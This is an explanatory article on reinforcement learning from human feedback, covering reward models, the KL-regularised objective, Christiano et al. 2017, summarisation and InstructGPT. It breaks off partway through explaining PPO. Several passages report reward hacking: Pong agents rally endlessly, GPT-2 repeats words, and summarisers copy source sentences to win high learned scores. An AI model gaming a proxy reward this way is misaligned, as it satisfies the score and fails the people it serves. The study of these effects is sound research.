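# Reward models in RLHF since 2017, and the case for learning a target distribution from preferences

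## From comparisons to a trained policy: the RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, today usually a language model, on people's judgements of its output. People mark which of two outputs they prefer. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score. Training then adjusts the original system until its outputs score well. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but would struggle to write a formula for one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to deep neural networks, using a reward model learned from comparisons of short video clips, and developers of language models later adopted it.

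Researchers have since questioned whether this process needs a reward model as an intermediate step. Some methods drop it and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Preference distillation, proposed in 2025, keeps the reward model as a teacher and drops only the reinforcement learning. It treats training as estimating an ideal distribution over answers rather than maximising a score. These proposals all respond to the same formula, the RLHF objective.

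### Language models and comparisons

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next; the computer draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

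So for any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. The reinforcement learning term for this is a policy, usually written $\pi$.

A comparison consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology and a new date, and the other suggests telling the professor that the student was busy. The labeller picks the first, so it is $y_w$.

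Labellers disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so the standard treatment makes the choice random. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

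Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess.

If a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with scores of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 (more exactly $\ln 2.5$, $\ln 1.5$ and 0), the formula predicts that A beats B 62.5% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 71.4% of the time. Any two of these probabilities determine the third. For example, odds of 5 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C imply odds of 5 to 2 for A over C. If real labellers preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores could reproduce their choices. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), the paper that proposes preference distillation, acknowledges this drawback but keeps the model because most earlier work uses it.

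In practice nobody knows the scores, only who won each comparison. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers often build it from a copy of the language model with a new final layer. They train it by adjusting its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

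where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Suppose labellers compare A with B a thousand times and A wins 625 of them. A reward model that puts A's chance at 62.5% has an average loss of 0.66. One that puts it at 90% does worse, with 0.93, because each of B's 375 wins then costs 2.30. With enough data the minimum lies at the true frequencies, so the loss recovers how often people prefer A as well as the fact that most do.

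It can't recover the absolute level of the scores, because adding 10 to all three changes none of the gaps between them and so none of the predicted choices. Setting C's score to 0 is therefore a convention.

### The objective and its solution

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to find the policy with the highest average score. On the three answers that policy always gives A. For a real language model the result would be worse than monotonous, since a reward model is only accurate on responses fairly like those it learned from, and a policy free to go anywhere may leave that region. So the RLHF objective contains a second term, which ties the policy to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the fine-tuned model from which this stage of training starts:

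$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. A larger $\beta$ penalizes the policy more for moving away from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

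The problem has an exact solution, and a few lines of algebra find it. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The last expression looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ don't add up to one. Call their sum $Z$ and divide by it:

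$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Now $\pi^*$ is a proper distribution, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second reaches its optimal value, zero, only when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and then normalised.

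The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory from the 2000s, and says researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues later solved the formula for the reward, which let them fold the reward model into the policy.

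Suppose the fine-tuned model, which serves as the reference policy, gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so it mostly produces the answer people like least. At $\beta=1$ the three weights are $0.1\times2.5=0.25$, $0.3\times1.5=0.45$ and $0.6\times1=0.60$. Dividing by their sum, 1.30, gives probabilities of about (0.19, 0.35, 0.46). At $\beta=0.1$ the multipliers are raised to the tenth power, so A's goes from 2.5 to about 9,500 and B's from 1.5 to about 58.

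| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 2.19 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.30 |

People prefer A to B in five comparisons out of eight, a mild preference. At $\beta=1$ the policy still gives C, the least popular answer, more often than either of the others, because the reference model did. At $\beta=0.1$ it gives A 98% of the time. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so how varied the trained model's answers are depends on the developer's choice of $\beta$ and reference model as well as on the labellers' preferences.

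### Forward and reverse KL

The rewritten objective shows that RLHF was a matching problem all along, since it minimises the divergence between the policy and $\pi^*$. The order of the two distributions matters, though, because KL isn't symmetric. With a target $q$ and a policy $\pi$, the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over the responses that the target would produce. The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$ averages over the responses that the policy produces. RLHF uses the reverse one, both in its penalty and in the rewritten form. (Usage wobbles here. Zeng and colleagues attach the label "forward" to the formula for the penalty, which most authors call reverse.)

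In a new example, the target distribution assigns probability 0.495 to each of two equally good answers and 0.01 to a bad one, and three policies all fail to match it.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Even: (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Narrow: (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| One answer only: (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.70 |

Forward KL is called "mode covering", a mode being a peak of the distribution, because it favours the even policy, which covers both good answers but gives the bad one a third of the time. Reverse KL is called "mode seeking" because it favours the narrow policy, which almost never gives the bad answer but also rarely gives one of the good ones. Forward KL becomes infinite when the policy gives no probability to an answer the target produces half the time. Reverse KL gives the same collapse a finite penalty, 0.70 here, because the missing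 answer adds nothing to the sum but the surplus probability on the remaining one does. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, therefore overstates the point when it describes reverse KL as letting a policy collapse to one mode without penalty.

Both divergences reach zero at the same place, so the direction matters only when the policy can't match the target exactly, and a real network never can. The 98% in the earlier example came from the target $\pi^*$, which was narrow because $\beta$ was small. A perfect forward-KL fit would have given the same distribution.

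There are also arguments for mode seeking. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that it makes a model forget less of what it knew before, because a policy that only has to put its probability somewhere good can move there without disturbing the rest. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), a small model trained on mathematics did better with a reverse-KL penalty towards the reference than with a forward one. The experimenters suspect that forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than is useful in mathematics. This result covers only one model and one kind of task, and variety should matter least on tasks with right answers.

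### Why training needs reinforcement learning

The formula for $\pi^*$ is exact, but people still train a policy because $Z$ is a sum over every possible response. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{510}$ different responses of a hundred tokens, too many for any computer to add up.

Sampling is a partial solution. *Learning When to Think* (2026) writes $Z$ as the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over responses drawn from the reference policy, and an average can always be estimated from a sample. But the exponential makes rare, high-scoring responses dominate. In the three-answer example at $\beta=0.1$, A supplies 98% of $Z$ although the reference produces it one time in ten. If the reference produced it one time in a hundred, A would still supply more than four fifths of $Z$, but a sample of ten responses would miss it nine times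 in ten, and the estimate would then be far too low. The rarer such a response is, the larger the sample needed to catch it.

Even if we knew $Z$ exactly, we could only compute the probability of a complete response. To generate a response, the model needs a probability for the first token, and computing that from $\pi^*$ requires summing over every possible continuation. *Beyond RLHF* calls sampling from such a distribution intractable in general.

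What remains is to take an ordinary network $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and push it towards $\pi^*$. The usual way to train a network is to compute how the loss changes with each parameter and step downhill. Here the policy affects the reward by way of discrete tokens drawn at random, and there is no slope to follow through a random draw. Reinforcement learning gets round this with an identity:

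$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The right-hand side needs only samples and their scores. REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm, draws responses from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. Most versions of this procedure first subtract a typical score, so that below-average responses lose probability. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard for RLHF, also limits how much a single update can change the policy. To include the KL penalty, developers subtract $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ from each response's score.

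For the three answers with $\beta=1$, training starts at the reference, where the penalty is zero and the average reward is 0.21. A scores 0.70 above that average, B 0.19 above and C 0.21 below, so A and B gain probability and C loses it. As A becomes more common than it was under the reference, its penalty grows. The probabilities stop changing at (0.19, 0.35, 0.46), where reward minus penalty is 0.26 for all three answers and no shift in probability can raise the objective. This value, $\beta\log Z$, is the objective's maximum. A real run only approximates this result because it uses a limited number of samples and a network that can't adjust each response separately.

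All of this requires a score for every response the policy produces, many thousands of them and nearly all new. Christiano and colleagues judged it prohibitively expensive to have people supply the reward directly. Instead, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons to give scores that reinforcement learning can maximise. *Beyond RLHF* similarly describes the reward model's main role in the objective as making alignment a reinforcement learning problem. But maximising is only one use for the scores. The scores 0.92, 0.41 and 0 also encode the fact that people choose A over B five times in eight, and a policy trained at $\beta=0.1$ preserves almost none of that information.

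## Christiano et al., 2017: a reward model learned from short video clips

Before 2017, the large successes of reinforcement learning came in domains with a well-specified reward, such as games with a score. Christiano and colleagues wanted to extend it to tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where nobody knows which function of a robot's sensor readings should be the reward. A programmer could write a rough version, but training often produces behaviour that maximises it without completing the task.

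If a person can demonstrate the task, imitation learning can copy the demonstration, and inverse reinforcement learning can infer a reward from it. Neither is much use for a simulated body with many joints and a nonhuman shape, because a person can't easily control it, though they can still see whether it walks well.

But people can't score everything a policy does in training. The policy is a network that picks joystick moves or joint torques based on what it observes, and it needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, which is over 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. For one game, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, about half a percent of the total, and the reward model scored the rest.

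### Learning from judgements before 2017

Smaller versions of the idea already existed. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people watch an agent play Tetris and signal approval or disapproval. By its third game the agent cleared more than 50 lines on average, and Knox and Stone reported that it learned about ten times as fast as the best agents without a trainer. The agent fits a model of the trainer's signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It doesn't add up future rewards because, as Knox and Stone explained in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), the trainer can consider an action's long-term effects before responding. This keeps the learning problem simple but requires the trainer to foresee the consequences of each move.

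Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked less of the person in *APRIL*. They were interested in swarm robots, where the goal is defined for the whole swarm and nobody can write a reward for a single robot. In their 2011 method, the robot performs a complete trial, or trajectory, and an expert says only whether it beats the best one so far. The method scores each trial $u$ as a weighted sum of the fractions of time the robot spent in various sensor-and-motor states. It chooses the weights so that, as far as possible, every winner scores higher than the trial it beat.

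*APRIL* added a rule for choosing which trial to show the expert next. Many sets of weights usually fit the rankings so far. For each candidate trial, the ideal rule scores the candidate and the current best trial under every such set, keeps the higher score from each set, and averages them. The expert sees the candidate with the highest average. The algorithm approximates this average because computing it exactly is intractable. On two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and setting drug doses for a cancer patient, *APRIL* caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rankings. A program simulated the expert in both.

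Akrour and colleagues noted that an expert may dislike a trial because of one fragment of it, and left learning from fragments to later work. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, did compare short runs, each pair starting from the same state. Their method doesn't maximise a reward at all. They assume that the expert has a target policy $\theta^*$ in mind and tends to prefer whichever run looks more like what that policy would have done:

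$$P(\xi_1\succ\xi_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta^*)-d(\xi_1,\theta^*)}{\sigma_r}\right)$$

Here $d(\xi,\theta^*)$ is the expected distance between a run $\xi$ and the runs that the target policy would produce from the same start. The constant $\sigma_r$ controls how often the expert errs, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic. The method uses Bayesian inference, starting with a broad prior over policies. Each answer raises the probability of the policies that make that answer likely. A sampling algorithm then draws policies from the updated distribution, and the learner keeps the most probable of them.

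Of these early methods, this one comes closest to learning a target distribution, since it treats the policy itself as the unknown and the comparisons as evidence about it. On the hill-climbing car, 50 well-chosen comparisons did as well as more than 500 random ones, though on two of the four benchmarks choosing carefully barely helped. All the answers came from a program that judged runs exactly as the model assumes, so the experiments show that the inference works if people judge this way, but not that they do. Another weakness is the distance function, because a meaningful one is hard to define in many domains, as Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*.

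Their survey sorts methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Some learn a policy directly, as Wilson and colleagues' does. Others learn a preference model, which predicts which of two actions is better in a given situation, and build a policy from the winning actions. A third group, including *APRIL* and the 2017 method, learns a utility function, which gives behaviour a numerical score. A utility function can evaluate new behaviour without further input from the expert, which is how a few thousand labels can cover 50 million steps. But the policy then optimises an estimate, including its errors.

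### Training the reward model and the policy together

Most earlier utility functions were linear in features that someone had chosen in advance. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the reward model and the policy, and for the Atari games both worked from screen images. Three processes run at once:

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the sum of the reward model's outputs.
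2. The system picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and sends them to a person to compare.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The processes run asynchronously, so the reward changes while the policy trains. Christiano et al. therefore used policy-gradient algorithms, which are related to REINFORCE and had already worked on problems with changing rewards.

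The clips last one to two seconds. The person can prefer one, call a tie or say that they can't tell. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, and the system discards the "can't tell" answers. The reward model scores single steps and a clip's score is their sum, so for clips $c_1$ and $c_2$ the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$\hat P(c_1\succ c_2)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)-\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)\Big)$$

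where $o_t$ is what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it does. In the robot tasks one judgement covers between 15 and 60 steps per clip, and the fit has to work out which of them mattered. A single comparison can't settle that, but over hundreds of them a kind of moment that keeps turning up in winning clips acquires a high reward.

The instructions told the Atari contractors to judge only what happens in the clip, and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or how it got into its position. People therefore judge which events are good, and reinforcement learning finds the actions that lead to them, which reverses the division of labour in *TAMER*.

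The instruction may also have helped with another difficulty. Clips from the middle of a run generally start in different situations, so one can look better because it began better. Wirth and colleagues write that they know of no algorithm that can handle comparisons between different starting states, even though their survey covers the algorithm of Christiano and colleagues. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that different starting states make comparisons harder to interpret, but their agents learned anyway.

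Noisy labels were a more ordinary problem. The experimenters assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

$$\hat P'=0.9\,\hat P+0.05$$

With the allowance, the prediction always stays between 5% and 95%. Suppose someone hits the wrong key on a pair whose scores differ by 10. Under the plain formula, this mistake adds a loss of 10, and fitting will change the rewards to reduce it. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed 3.0, and near that limit small changes to the rewards barely affect the loss, so the mistake has little influence.

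The reward is also an average over an ensemble, normally of three networks. Each trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the system rescales each network's outputs before averaging them. To choose which pairs of clips to ask about, the system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has every network predict the winner of each pair, and selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the answer, as *APRIL* tries to do.

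Labelling begins with clips from an untrained policy, which supply a quarter of all comparisons in the robot tasks and 500 in each Atari game. Labelling then continues at a decreasing rate. The Atari reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent behaviour has enough influence on it.

This design has no equivalent of the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. The policy starts from random weights, so there is no sensible reference policy to keep it near. If the policy drifts into behaviour that the reward model misjudges, the main remedy is to collect new human comparisons.

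### What the comparisons taught

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward and hid it from the learner. The experimenters blanked out the score on the Atari screen. They also let episodes continue after a robot fell over, because ending them would reveal that falling is bad. Some runs used human labels, and others used labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

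Eight of the tasks involved robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. With 700 labels per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight, though training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, it did slightly better than reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward also favours behaviour that usually comes just before success, so the policy is rewarded earlier. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient compared with simulated ones, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were clearly better, apparently because the contractors were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

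The Ant result shows how much those instructions contributed. For the Hopper robot, they specified which joint counted as its centre and ranked movement to the right first, with height as the tiebreaker. So these benchmark runs test whether comparisons can convey a goal already put into words, but not whether they can reveal what people want when nobody has spelled it out, which is a harder problem.

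The seven Atari games were more difficult, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. With simulated labels, the results against reinforcement learning on the real score were as follows:

| Game | Result with simulated labels |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Much improvement, but never equal |
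| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was from the real score |

On most games, agents trained on human labels did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer. Contractors' mistakes and disagreements may explain the gap. They also worked in bursts, which may have concentrated the labels on a narrow stretch of play. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

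In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on the contractors' labels outperformed the one that learned from the real score with the same family of algorithm. Enduro is a driving game in which the player has to overtake other cars, which random exploration rarely manages, and the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking. However, each human-label curve comes from a single run, while the others average three or five, so small gaps between them don't mean much.

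Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and the experiments with human labels required 30 minutes to 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but this took less than ten times as long because the clips were so short. They estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were so close, they saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further.

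Christiano et al. then tested the method on the kind of task it was meant for, behaviour with no existing reward function. The Hopper robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. An Enduro driver learned from about 1,300 to keep level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background disrupted this. The experimenters made these comparisons themselves, and the evidence consists of videos, since there is no score to check a backflip against.

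It is less certain whether the method tolerates bad labels. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it with PPO and tested it, alongside a newer method called PEBBLE, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks, using simulated teachers with various human failings. Both methods did fairly well when the labels were correct but often did poorly when the teacher flipped 10% of its answers, or drew them at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, even though the reward model assumes errors of the second kind. The loss that Lee and colleagues give for the rebuilt version leaves out the 10% allowance for random answers, so their result is stronger evidence against the general approach than against that safeguard. On a four-legged walking task, a teacher who could declare ties or skip poor pairs was more useful than one who always picked the true winner.

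### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using simulated labels. Choosing questions by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random. Using clips instead of single frames mattered more. On the robot tasks, they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, and people needed a moment to understand a clip of any length. The experimenters therefore looked for the shortest clip length at which this initial moment no longer made up most of the evaluation time.

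Another variant fitted the reward model to the true total reward of each clip instead of to comparisons. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though total rewards also include how much better one clip is than another. The likely reason is that the size of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes exact values hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the experimenters had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better.

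In the most important test, all the labels came at the beginning, and the reward model then stayed fixed while the policy kept training. The results were poor. On Pong, where a player scores by getting the ball past the opponent's paddle, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The early clips probably explain this. An untrained Pong player misses most balls and wins few points, so a comparison between two of its clips depends mostly on whether it missed. Suppose the reward model learns to assign −1 to a lost point and 0 to everything else, because the clips contain almost no won points. An endless rally and a winning shot then both earn 0. A policy that rallies forever gets the maximum learned reward, but its true score stays at zero.

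The reward model could predict comparisons between clips like the ones it had learned from, but the policy produced different clips as it trained. Wrong or scarce labels can't explain the failure, because the simulated labels were always right and this variant had as many as the full method on the robot tasks and only slightly fewer on Atari (5,000 against 5,500). In the full method, new pairs would eventually have compared a won point with a stretch of rallying, and the labels would have raised the reward for winning. Christiano and colleagues conclude that human feedback generally has to continue alongside reinforcement learning.

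The experiment supports a somewhat narrower claim, because it changed two things at once. The reward model was trained only on clips from an untrained policy, and it was not updated once the policy began to exploit its gaps. A fixed dataset with plenty of skilled play would have had better coverage and might have been enough for Pong. The starting point also matters. A policy that begins with random weights ends up behaving nothing like it did at first, whereas a language model is already competent when preference training starts, and the KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. A fixed reward model should therefore stay useful for longer with a language model. Later experiments measured how far a policy can be optimised against a fixed reward model before true quality begins to fall.

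## Summarisation and InstructGPT: the reward model moves into language

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method of Christiano and colleagues to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They trained it to continue passages from books in a happier or more vivid style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. OpenAI and Anthropic soon extended the approach to much larger models. All of those models are now obsolete, so their win rates and costs are historical figures, but Zeng and colleagues (2026) still present the procedure as the standard one.

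### What changed with text

The reward model scored every time step in the robot tasks, but in text it scores only the finished response. The whole response therefore counts as one action, even though the policy still picks one token at a time. Because all the responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, text avoids the difficulty of comparing video clips that often started from different situations. However, a single score doesn't show which words raised or lowered it, so reinforcement learning has to infer this from many samples.

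The reward model itself is a language model. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from GPT-2, so the network had learned a great deal about English before it saw its first comparison. Labellers picked the best of four responses, which gave more information for each prompt they had to read. The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally to four options:

$$P(y_b\text{ is best}\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3}e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

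The third change was the KL penalty in the RLHF objective. Without it, GPT-2 produced strings like "easily easily easily", which the reward model scored highly. In the style tasks, labellers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

To test the optimisation on its own, Ziegler and colleagues trained a smaller model with a known reward, the score of a program that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. Because they knew the reward, they could estimate the best average score possible at each distance from the original model by drawing many samples from that model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$, as the formula for $\pi^*$ prescribes. After training on 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policy still scored well below this optimum, although longer training closed most of the gap. So even with the right reward,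 reinforcement learning can produce a policy some way from $\pi^*$.

### Copying, and the move to batches

For the style tasks, 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations labellers preferred to the original's 88% of the time for happiness and 86% for vividness. Using 20,000 comparisons did no better. Collecting all the labels from the original model's output worked as well as continuing to collect them during training, whereas in the 2017 experiments, stopping the labelling early had ruined the results.

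Summarisation took more data and went less well. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels over the course of training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Labellers then compared the trained model's summaries with several alternatives:

| Alternative | Trained model's win rate, Reddit | Trained model's win rate, news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
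| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model that beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the source's first three sentences turned out to be mostly copying. It copied 98% of its sentences from the source on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. It did choose which sentences to copy, and would skip an opening like "hi" or "hello". Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no false statements in 26 of 30 Reddit summaries, compared with 8 of 30 from the model trained on human-written summaries.

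The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeller who mainly checks for copied text can work quickly. When choosing the best of four summaries or continuations, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the labellers only around 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The Pong agents of 2017 had failed because correct labels didn't cover the behaviour that mattered, whereas this reward model seems to have learned what the labellers chose, and those choices were the problem.

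Continuous labelling seemed to help with summaries. The model trained that way beat one trained on a fixed set of 60,000 labels in 64% of the Reddit comparisons and 65% of the news ones, though the paper's introduction puts the Reddit figure at 71%. These results are noisy, since the 60,000-label model lost to a 30,000-label model 60% of the time on Reddit. Continuous labelling also made quality control harder, because by the time anyone identified a poor labeller, some of that person's answers had already gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches instead and freezing the reward model while the policy trains.

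In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) did this and also worked much more closely with their labellers, training them, answering their questions in a chat room and continually checking their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of summary comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The policies had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

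Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the one the original poster wrote. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the posters' summaries. The larger policy did better still, winning about 65% of the time after a correction for its longer summaries. Length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

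This is strong evidence that comparisons helped, but it doesn't show that they were the best use of the money. Collecting them took thousands of hours of labelling, and Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford an equivalent amount of high-quality written summaries to train a model for comparison. The imitation models learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had already written.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" also found a limit to how far a policy could usefully be optimised against the reward model. The researchers trained a series of policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers' ratings rose at first and then fell, while the predicted ratings stayed high. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

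### The InstructGPT pipeline

Summarisation is one task with fairly clear standards. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same approach to almost anything that customers typed into an early OpenAI interface, from story requests to questions about code. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, in sizes of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and called the results InstructGPT. About 40 contractors provided the data for a pipeline with three stages:

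1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. The result is the reference policy.
2. **Reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranks between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. A reward model then learns from the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
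3. **Reinforcement learning.** The policy starts as a copy of the reference and answers about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody supplies labels. The reward model scores each response, and PPO adjusts the policy.

The rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but these are far from independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in as many as eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, which also reduced computation because the network processed each response only once.

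To save money, most comparisons were judged by one contractor each, although two contractors judging the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time. The data therefore consist of hard labels, which record only which response won, even where a second contractor might well have chosen the other. The reward model can learn that a preference is weak only by generalising from similar comparisons in which contractors chose differently.

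PPO takes each token in a sampled response and computes the ratio between its probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced the sample. It multiplies this ratio by the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the response turned out than expected, and then adjusts the policy to increase the result. To keep each update small, it clips the ratio to a narrow range around 1, so that pushing a probability further in the favourable direction gains nothing:

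$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio, $\hat A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is the width of the range. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that taking the minimum makes the objective pessimistic, since it can never exceed the unclipped version. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward and is trained alongside the policy (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026).

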